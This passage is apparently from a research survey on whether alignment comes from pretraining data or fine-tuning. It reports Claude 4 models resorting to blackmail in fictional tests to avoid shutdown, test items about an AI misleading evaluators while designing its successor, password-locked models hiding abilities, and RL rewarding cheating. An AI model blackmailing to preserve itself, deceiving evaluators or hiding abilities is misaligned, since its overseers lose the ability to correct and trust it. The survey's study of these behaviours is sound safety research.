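Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test of the alignment prior. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI. The baseline model got the unfiltered text. For the filtered model, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI, along with stories of robots and other intelligent beings behaving badly, or about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two models got the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, including news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots. These documents made up about 1% of all tokens. The AIs took the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

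To measure the effect, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on published material about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or mislead the evaluators and make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so that they could test whether the effect carries over to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

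All four models then had the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The prompt for the post-trained models began with a description of the model as "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Pretraining text | Base model, articles | Base model, textbook | Post-trained, articles | Post-trained, textbook |
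|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, which fits what Maini and colleagues found. The effect was almost as large on the textbook questions, and most of it remained after post-training. Without the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the figures were still 35% for the unfiltered model and 13% for the aligned one.

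The result for misaligned documents is much harder to explain. They made the base model slightly worse, as the theory predicts, but after post-training it made misaligned choices only 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Yet when they added misaligned documents only in midtraining, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 42% of the time, so the explanation would have to depend on timing. The rate had also fallen sharply early in midtraining, while the model was still being trained on misaligned documents, and the team found no obvious cause. Because each model cost about $35,000, they trained each version only once and can't say how much such results vary from run to run.

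Capability fell slightly. On seven standard benchmarks, the post-trained baseline averaged 49% and the model with aligned documents throughout averaged 45%. Instruction-following scores didn't change, but scores on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%. Misaligned documents also lowered the average, to 46%, so the loss probably has little to do with the moral content of the added text.

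### What the questions can show

Tice and colleagues describe their test as simplistic, and its main weakness is the two-choice format. They checked the questions on GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The right answers are therefore easy to spot, at least for a strong model. A small model that picks them has learned what people expect a good AI to choose. The test doesn't show whether it would act that way over a long task with real tools, and models of this size can't do such tasks well enough to check.

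The documents also closely resembled the test. The textbook questions rule out simple memorising, but the same model wrote them in the same format, on the same themes. When the team instead added fiction with admirable AIs during midtraining, the improvement was much smaller. This fiction included public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion. The team suggests that many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, or that a small model can't generalise from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions. Either way, much of the drop from 45% to 9% seems to depend on documents that describe the kind of decision being tested.

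The post-trained baseline, which scored 34%, is also weaker than it looks, because it had not been fine-tuned on the behaviour being tested. Its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous content, and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking. Allen Institute's OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model of about the same size, made misaligned choices only 8% of the time with the same prompt. That matches the model pretrained on aligned documents, so adding such documents isn't the only way to get a low score.

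The documents also don't protect a model from every kind of later training. The aligned model kept its low rate of misalignment through further harmless training, but fine-tuning on subtly bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four models broadly misaligned.

### From the first token or only at the end?

If alignment documents work only when a model reads them from the start, a developer has to repeat pretraining to change them. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents late, either during all of midtraining or in an extra billion tokens of training after it. Each late version used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with 5.5 billion for the versions with documents throughout. These are the results on the article questions, with the same prompt as before for the post-trained models.

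| Documents added | Aligned, base | Aligned, post-trained | Misaligned, base | Misaligned, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| In midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| In the extra billion tokens only | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

Adding aligned documents only during midtraining worked as well after post-training as including them throughout training, and it used less than a tenth as much synthetic text. Even less may be enough, because most of the change during midtraining came early. This is good news for developers, but it weakens the argument that models have to learn values from the start of pretraining.

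*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* makes the strongest case for starting alignment during pretraining. Its models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Another language model wrote short first-person reflections on about a tenth of the documents, judging their content by the principles of a written constitution. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and totaled about 2.7 billion. A special marker introduced each reflection and, later, the assistant's replies in conversation, to connect the voice in the reflections with the assistant.

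The researchers trained one model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on them only at the end. Exactly the same tokens counted towards the loss in both, so the comparison separates timing from quantity, which the 2023 experiment by Korbak and colleagues did not. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one, which did no better than a model trained without reflections. With a smaller model and a fifth of the training text, the early model's advantage was only about 4 points, so the benefit may grow with scale. However, adding the reflections at the end was enough against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

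These results don't necessarily contradict those of Tice and colleagues, whose documents described the same kind of decision that the test questions covered. Adding such documents late in training may be enough to teach a model the expected answer to a familiar question. The reflections commented on ordinary web pages, so the model had to infer what the constitution implied for an AI in a dilemma. But both studies rely on multiple-choice answers and essentially one training run per condition, and a 19-point difference between two runs needs to be replicated.

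The early model's advantage on the dilemmas also depended on fine-tuning it with responses that had the same voice and values as the reflections. With the original responses to the same prompts, the advantage largely disappeared. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* calls fine-tuning on the matching responses persona binding, and the usual set for it had 300,000 conversations. Raising the share of safety examples in that set from zero to 60% made the models harder to jailbreak but hardly changed their choices in the dilemmas. This is the best evidence so far that some conduct is difficult to add through fine-tuning alone.

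### Anthropic's stories about good AIs

Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis after its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, for example to stop an engineer from shutting them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than training that accidentally rewarded such behaviour or behaviour that spread from training on other tasks. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the tests had the model act on its own with tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this account.

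The team then trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and fictional stories about admirable AIs. After a small amount of ordinary conversational fine-tuning, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. Even 14 million tokens of stories alone had a clear effect.

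Fiction worked much better here than it did for Tice and colleagues, who used nearly 900 million tokens of it. Anthropic's models are more capable, and its stories described the characters' reasons and inner life as well as their actions. Either difference could explain the gap, but Anthropic's team isn't sure what makes the stories work.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. But the tasks in that stage were meant to make the model more harmless, so they pushed it in the same direction as the documents. Commercial models also go through reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks, which may reward cutting corners, and the team doesn't claim that its methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat on them.

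### Can documents replace fine-tuning examples?

The LessWrong critic of LIMA pointed out that the same good answers can come from different motives. If training on documents beforehand could determine which motive a model learns from such answers, a developer might need fewer examples. *Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), explores this approach. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), describes that paper as the first to show that documents added in midtraining can shape what a model learns from ambiguous fine-tuning and improve behaviour that the fine-tuning never covered.

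Baines and colleagues then tested how far this goes, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter that shares work out fairly or hire the cheapest crew. They midtrained one model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about cost-cutting clerks. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fit either rule. When the researchers later made the two rules conflict, each model usually followed the rule in its documents, as intended. The first followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

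The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk broke the charter to save money, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would not have noticed the change.

The researchers also tested whether documents could make up for missing examples. The charter had seven clauses, and this time the fine-tuning examples clearly demonstrated five of them. Models learned those five fully whether or not they had been trained on documents about the charter. On the two clauses that the examples left out, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the documents described the two clauses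 without showing a clerk applying them.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues cite a similar finding from OpenAI researchers, who reported in March 2026 that the effects of alignment midtraining tended to disappear during training for reasoning.

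Most of these experiments used one invented setting and one run per condition, and leading labs' internal methods may work better. The experiments also don't contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic's later training was consistent with its documents. But real post-training data contains mistakes and mixed incentives, and contamination could easily reach 2%.

### Billions of tokens and a thousand examples

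Tice and colleagues trained their aligned model on 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, more than 7,000 times the length of LIMA's fine-tuning set. The reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* were about 3,600 times as long as LIMA's set. These amounts seem at first to contradict the claim that alignment takes very little data.

These results are still compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis. A small set of examples may bring out a well-behaved assistant only if the base model has already learned what one is like. The small set would then depend on large-scale pretraining data rather than replace it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closest to testing this, since the values it introduced in pretraining appeared only when the fine-tuning matched them, but it fine-tuned on 300,000 conversations and didn't test whether a thousand would be enough.

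Token counts are also a poor guide to influence. In the trading world, 164 fine-tuning examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. This is impressive evidence that a small set can be powerful, though here its effect was harmful. It also undercuts the claim that fine-tuning always comes too late to change how a model behaves.

The pretraining studies lack a fair comparison with a small fine-tuning set aimed at the same conduct. Tice and colleagues didn't fine-tune their baseline on even a thousand good answers to dilemmas about deception and power, so their results can't show how much of the gap such a set would have closed.

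Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried something close to this. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations, about four times the size of LIMA's set, cut misconduct in the blackmail and sabotage tests from 22% to about 1%. Matching that result with examples resembling the tests took about 85 million tokens. The quality of the responses was crucial. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, misconduct fell only to 19%. But Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through Anthropic's full training, including safety training, so the small set corrected a finished assistant rather than turning a base model into one.

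## Whether fine-tuning teaches new abilities or brings out old ones

A thousand examples can turn a base model into an assistant only if the model can already do most of what an assistant does. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines post-training as eliciting an ability if it only makes the model more reliable at something it could already produce, and as creating one if it lets the model produce something it couldn't produce before. Much of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, including LIMA's win rates, consists of higher scores after training, which don't show whether an ability was elicited or created.

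### Where base and aligned models disagree

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing aligned and base models token by token. They had an aligned model, such as Llama 2 7B Chat, answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each point, they gave the base model the same prompt and partial answer and checked where it ranked the aligned model's choice. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and one of its top three 92.2% of the time.

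Most of the differences were in stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal, such as "sorry". In one answer, the key word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were all the base model's top predictions. The two models differed most in the first few tokens and less as the answer went on.

If the base and aligned models agree on 78% of tokens, they still differ on about 45 tokens in a 200-token answer. The comparison also favors the base model, because at every step it continues a partial answer that the aligned model wrote. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare this to chess, where a weak engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which 5% to change could be very complicated.

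### Aligning a model with a prompt

If fine-tuning mainly changes a model's style, a prompt should be able to do the same without any training. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three sample exchanges. In these, the user asks about renewable energy, asks the model to play a detective, and asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The last sample answer explains the ethical problem and suggests better ways to deal with the friend. GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to another 200. The average ratings follow.

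| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Developer's aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

GPT-4's own answers scored about 4.8. These scores come from a model judge and may reflect style, as in the comparisons Raghavendra and colleagues ran. Lin and colleagues also warn that coding, maths and tool use may still need training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) supports their warning about maths. On grade-school problems, URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy only from 3.7% to 4.9%, while Meta's chat version of the model scored 23.0%.

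URIAL also does worse in longer conversations and on newer models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested it on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's first answer and then its answer to a follow-up question, each out of 10.

| Model | URIAL, first answer | Aligned version, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Aligned version, follow-up |
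|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Part of URIAL's success also came from the settings used to generate text. With no examples, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on first answers when it always picked the most probable token and avoided repeating itself. URIAL raised the score only to 7.00.

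Zhao and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. For Mistral, the two did equally well on first answers with up to 50 examples. Prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving up to 4,000. Llama 3.1 8B needed 2,000 to 4,000 fine-tuning examples to match what 20 to 30 achieved in a prompt.

Fine-tuning on the examples improved the model's answers to follow-up questions, even though none of the examples contained one. Putting the same examples in the prompt made those answers worse. The examples could hardly have taught the model to handle a second question, so fine-tuning must have brought out an ability it already had. The prompt suppressed that ability, probably by leading the model to copy the examples' one-question pattern.

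A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the ability was there. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they write that fine-tuning was the best way to recover the ability without the password, and that examples in the prompt worked only "okay". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also finds that abilities are often present when prompting alone can't bring them out.

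### Learning to follow instructions without seeing any

Hewitt and colleagues deleted the prompts from the LIMA set and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,030 responses alone. This training could show the model what good answers look like, but not which request each one answers. In comparisons judged by a language model, its answers still beat those of a model trained on the complete pairs 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model's answers won 2.4% of the time against the same model.

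Even before fine-tuning, the base model could apparently match responses to instructions. In 80.4% of cases, it assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a response to some other instruction. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figure was 77.4%. The base model failed to respond to instructions because it assigned a higher probability to other kinds of text, such as more questions, than to any response.

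Models could answer general questions without being fine-tuned on good answers to them. Models fine-tuned only on 1,000 maths solutions won 23.7% of comparisons against the LIMA-tuned model, and models fine-tuned only on 571 poems won 22.9%. Both kinds of model could explain how US states got their names, although the maths model tended to end its answers with four hash marks and a number, as its training examples did. Fine-tuning on chess games failed, and the resulting model replied to nearly everything with chess moves.

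Hewitt and colleagues finally tried using three handwritten rules, with no training, to adjust the base model's probabilities at each token. The rules made an ending more likely as the answer got longer, penalised tokens that had already appeared, and made 15 particular words more or less likely by fixed amounts. The base model with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons.

Winning a quarter of comparisons against a small LIMA-tuned model is a low standard, and Hewitt and colleagues say that only one of the three rule-based answers they print is really good. Because Llama 2 may have seen instruction data in pretraining, they repeated the test without prompts on an early OLMo model whose developers hadn't deliberately included such data, and it won 43.7% of comparisons. These experiments are better evidence for elicitation than LIMA's own results, because the training data left out what the model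 appeared to learn. But they concern ordinary requests and provide little evidence about hard problems.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

It is hard to compare a prompt of a thousand tokens with a thousand training examples or a hundred changed parameters. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues measure all three by the length of a computer program.

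They define a task *T* by its possible inputs, its possible outputs, how often each input comes up, and a rule for scoring outputs. For grade-school maths, the inputs are problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

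$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\ \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

If δ is 90%, this is the number of bits in the shortest program that solves 90% of the problems. The program has to contain everything it needs, including enough English to read the questions, so it is presumably very long. The conditional complexity is the same quantity when the program can also use a model's parameters, θ, at no cost:

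$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\ \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Subtracting C(T<sub>δ</sub> | θ) from C(T<sub>δ</sub>) gives the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks have a high C(T<sub>δ</sub>) but a low C(T<sub>δ</sub> | θ), even for a high δ. A short program is then enough to make the model good at these tasks.

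Each way of adapting a model becomes a short Python script with some material attached:

- For a prompt, the material is the compressed text of the prompt.
- For fine-tuning data, it is the compressed examples. The program unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them, and then answers the questions.
- For an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an otherwise unchanged model, it is those parameters, usually at 16 bits each.

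The model itself compresses the text. A token that the model gives probability *p* takes up −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%. This is the penalty from the training loss in different units. Text that the model already predicts well takes up almost no space, so the compressed text holds roughly the information that the model lacked.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs of each kind and kept the best score at each length. Prompts mostly scored highest at the shortest lengths, fine-tuning data at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest.

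### From 545 bytes to six gigabytes

The experiments used checkpoints of Olmo 3 and the smaller SmolLM3 from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before midtraining. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%.

Most of those bits are the script. The scripts for prompts are 3,704 bits long, so if this program was a prompt, as most of the shortest ones were, only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes, were left for its text. That is about one line of plain text, which is too little to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of this maths. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 150 kilobytes, more than 270 times as long as this one, and even longer programs didn't improve the score much.

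Evidence from training very few parameters also suggests that fine-tuning brings out existing abilities. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (at most 200 bytes at 16 bits each) can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model.

SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, is a weak counterexample because its maths result probably overstates how much information fine-tuning has to add. Its score stopped rising only when the program reached about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. A program of that size is evidently a complete copy of the retrained model, since 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each come to 48 billion bits. A program that held the training data and repeated the training should score the same. The paper puts its whole maths dataset at about 30 million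 bits, less than 4 megabytes, so the true complexity is probably more than a thousand times smaller than the plateau suggests.

However, finding a short program may take many examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained every adapter on the full dataset, which for maths meant 395,000 examples, and a developer may need all of them to find a small adapter that works. Their results support Zhou and colleagues' claim that adaptation adds little to what a model knows, but they don't show that a thousand examples are enough to find the right adaptation.

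The lengths are also only upper bounds, because no procedure can find the shortest program in general. Nor can anyone estimate C(T<sub>δ</sub>), the complexity without a model, so the paper never measures how much the models contribute. The count also leaves out Python and its software libraries. Switching to another programming language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which matters little in theory but could be larger than a 545-byte program.

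### What post-training adds

The researchers repeated the measurements on the same models before pretraining and after post-training. With random parameters, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on maths. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, with a program of 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). After post-training, the model performed near its best with short programs, and lengthening them beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference.

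Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe this as a collapse in complexity. Post-training moves the information into the parameters, which the definition counts as free, rather than removing it. This took 37.5 billion tokens of data for SmolLM3 and 45 billion for the Olmo 3 family. Some of that data came from the benchmark itself, since both models' post-training sets included training data for GSM8K and for IFEval, the instruction-following test. The researchers acknowledge that this could partly explain the collapse, and they ran two other tasks, including translation, to separate out the effect.

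Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best maths score from 58.4% to 82.8%. No program in the study, not even a full retrained copy, reached the higher score from the pretrained model. Either later training taught the model something new, or the researchers missed better programs. Midtraining may account for part of the gain, because SmolLM3's developers trained it on 3.2 trillion tokens between the first stage of pretraining and post-training.

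### Replies to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept the evidence from Raghavendra and colleagues and from Lambert that scores keep rising with more examples, but deny that it contradicts the hypothesis. Their definition includes the target score δ, and reaching a very high δ may take any amount of information. A model can therefore need little information to do a task well but much more to do it as well as possible.

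This is a fair reply, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The paper does not specify how short a program or how high a score counts as superficial, so either side can cite the curve it reports.

Chen and colleagues offered a stricter test. They trained a new output layer to match the aligned model's probabilities and left the rest of the base model unchanged. The output layer is the last step in the network, which turns its internal summary of the text into a score for each possible next token. In their view, changing this layer can restyle the text but can't affect how the model processes its input or reasons, so any of the aligned model's behavior that the new layer recovers is superficial.

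| Llama 2 7B | Base model | New output layer only | Fully aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers both true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Grade-school maths solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |

On these tests, the safety gain was entirely superficial. For maths, the new layer recovered an average of 58% of the gain across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. In one example, both the aligned model and the one with the new layer calculated that a customer had spent $204, $160 and $330 on pastries. The aligned model added these up to $694, while the model with the new layer got $894. The two answers differ in many words, but only the first digit of the total makes the second one wrong. This is a problem for Lin and colleagues' percentages, which count that digit the same as a word like "However".

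Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to the output layer. When they tried the method on Olmo 3 7B, it produced programs that were longer and less accurate than their best ones. In Llama 2 7B, the output layer has about 131 million parameters, which at 16 bits each would make a program nearly half a million times as long as the 4,358-bit one. Chen and colleagues' result shows that aligned models do something in maths that a change of wording can't reproduce, but a base model might be able to do the same after a small change elsewhere in the network.

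### How much of the first jump is format?

An unadapted base model can fail a maths problem in several ways. It may solve the problem but put the answer where the scoring program can't find it, or go on to invent another problem. It may also state a wrong answer with no working. Fixing the first two faults changes only the format. One can't tell from accuracy alone how much of Olmo 3 32B's rise to 72.2% came from fixing each fault.

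Models learn format first, as the error counts of Raghavendra and colleagues showed. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use a simple mathematical model to explain why in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A format contains little information, so a network learns it quickly, and early progress mostly reflects learning the format. To measure ability, they recommend scoring only the answer tokens. They also show how one example can be enough to select a skill. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reasonably reply "4" or "A simple addition problem", and a single example shows which kind of reply is wanted.

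But a change that looks like formatting can also make a model reason better. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made Olmo 3 7B begin every answer with the same two tokens, a full stop with a blank line and then "Okay". These tokens contain no maths and no instruction to reason, yet accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

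The opening word changed how the model worked. Phrases such as "let me double-check" appeared in 97% of answers that began with "Okay", but in only 5% of those that began with "To". Length doesn't explain the gain, since some other openings produced answers twice as long and scored below the untouched model. Writing out the steps of a problem and checking the result is much of what people mean by reasoning, but it is also a format in Zhou and colleagues' sense, a way of writing that the model picked up from its training text.

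Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to Olmo 3's midtraining data, where "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. They changed "okay" to "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and trained the model again. Answers that began with "Chicken" were then right 37.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. So the reasoning that two tokens bring out came partly from purpose-written text that the developers added late in training, rather than from ordinary web pages. Some of it must have come from earlier training, because "Okay" already helped somewhat before midtraining. They found no opening that worked for Llama 3.1 8B.

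Much of the first jump in maths therefore seems to come from getting the model to answer in a particular way, which includes showing its working. This change is more than formatting, but it isn't a new ability in a model that needed only two tokens to improve.

### An experiment that could separate the two

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that researchers should test the base model before any training and predict what the training will do. They would first sample many answers to each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

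$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time will usually seem beyond its ability after a single try, but the model has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. Someone also has to read a sample of the successful answers, because the model can guess correctly when the answer is a small whole number. A second measurement is whether the model can carry out each step of a solution separately.

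If the base model already produces complete solutions in some of its tries, training should mainly make them more frequent. Scores on the first try would rise, but scores over many tries would barely change. If the trained model solves problems that the base model never solved in thousands of tries, training has added something. That would be a new combination of skills if the base model could already do each step, and a new skill if it couldn't.

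Qu cites evidence on both sides. In one study of reinforcement learning, base models often caught up with the trained versions when given enough tries. In another, researchers taught models two functions separately, and reinforcement learning then taught them to apply one to the output of the other. Qu's own experiments used three small models and artificial tasks. Some models could do every step reliably but didn't improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps fixed this. So a small set of examples can make a large difference even when the model already has all the basic skills.

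Teaching a skill that is wholly missing may be much harder. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of models with up to 8 billion parameters, reports that adapters fail to teach such a skill and that full fine-tuning works only if it lasts about as long as pretraining. If that holds generally, even a million examples would not be enough. Facts are easier to add, as the test with recent news showed. Even talkie learned to fix a few software bugs, though only with a very large fine-tuning set.

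Donoway and colleagues propose a measurement that works for supervised fine-tuning:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's loss on example *i* just before it trains on that example, *n* is the number of examples, and *L*<sub>test</sub> is the finished model's average loss on new ones. The excess description length (EDL) is the amount of useful information the model absorbed from the data. If the loss averages 3 bits per example during training, and the finished model's loss averages 1 bit per new example, a thousand examples have added 2,000 bits. When fine-tuning only elicits an ability, the loss should drop almost at once, and each further example should add less information. When it teaches a skill with many parts, each example should add more and more until the data has covered all the parts. These predictions come from simplified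 models, and the EDL also depends on the training method.

These tests would be most useful on the maths curve of Raghavendra and colleagues, which kept rising long after the first 100 examples. A researcher could take a fully open base model, sample a thousand answers to each problem, and grade them without regard to layout. The researcher would then train one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on solutions with the same layout but wrong reasoning. Any gain the two copies shared would be due to format. If the base model had already solved nearly all the problems at least once, with sound reasoning, the later examples would have made it more reliable. If many problems became solvable only after training on the full set, the examples would have taught the model something that a smaller set could not bring out.

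## Whether better examples can stand in for more examples

A developer with a fixed budget for fine-tuning data can spend it on more examples or better ones. Open-weight releases since 2023 give some idea of which option developers preferred, because many developers published the size of their instruction set and a few compared it with alternatives.

### From 9,000 conversations to two million

Stanford's Alpaca, released in March 2023, was trained on 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses written by an OpenAI model. Vicuna followed within weeks, trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a model judge to compare an assistant's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's. On this test, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna won 4.2% of comparisons and Alpaca won 2.6%, according to leaderboard figures that Zhao and colleagues reproduce in *Long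 Is More for Alignment*. Vicuna's answers were also 2.6 times as long, so the gap can't be credited to dataset size, data source or answer length alone.

A Berkeley group directly tested whether more data helps by training two versions of its model, Koala. It fine-tuned one on about 30,000 shared ChatGPT dialogues and 87,000 question-and-answer pairs, with answers from people or ChatGPT, and the other on the same data plus a large amount from open collections. Human raters slightly preferred the version trained on less data. The gap may have been chance, but the extra data evidently hadn't helped.

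Guanaco (May 2023) is a version of LLaMA that researchers at the University of Washington fine-tuned on about 9,000 conversations written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project. It was a better chatbot than the same base model fine-tuned on 450,000 examples from FLAN v2, a collection of older language tasks with mostly short answers. However, the model trained on FLAN v2 scored higher on the knowledge test MMLU.

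A month later, the Allen Institute and the University of Washington published the first Tülu study, which compared 12 instruction sets by fine-tuning the same base models on each. No single set did best on every test, but a mix of about 490,000 examples had the best average. For Tülu 2, the team cut the mix to 326,000 examples.

Meta's Llama 2 (July 2023) is the clearest case of a large company choosing quality over quantity. Meta set aside millions of examples from outside datasets, found that a smaller number from its own paid annotators worked better, and stopped collecting them at 27,540. It then moved its annotators to comparing responses, and they produced more than a million comparisons for preference training. Llama 2 is therefore evidence that a company can stop collecting examples early if it spends heavily on preference data.

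After that, the datasets grew. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, describe two of the largest open ones, the Tülu 3 mix and Hugging Face's SmolTalk, built for its small SmolLM2 models. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, use the two million examples released for Ling 2.0, a Chinese model family.

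| Release | Year | Instruction examples | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2023 | 52,000 | An OpenAI model |
| Vicuna | 2023 | 70,000 | Shared ChatGPT conversations |
| Koala (smaller version) | 2023 | about 117,000 | ChatGPT dialogues, human and ChatGPT answers |
| Guanaco | 2023 | about 9,000 | Volunteers |
| Tülu | 2023 | about 490,000 | Mix of public sets |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 27,540 | Paid annotators |
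| Tülu 2 | 2023 | 326,000 | Mix of public sets |
| SmolLM2 | 2024 | 1.04 million | Mostly other models |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | 939,344 | Public sets and GPT-4o |
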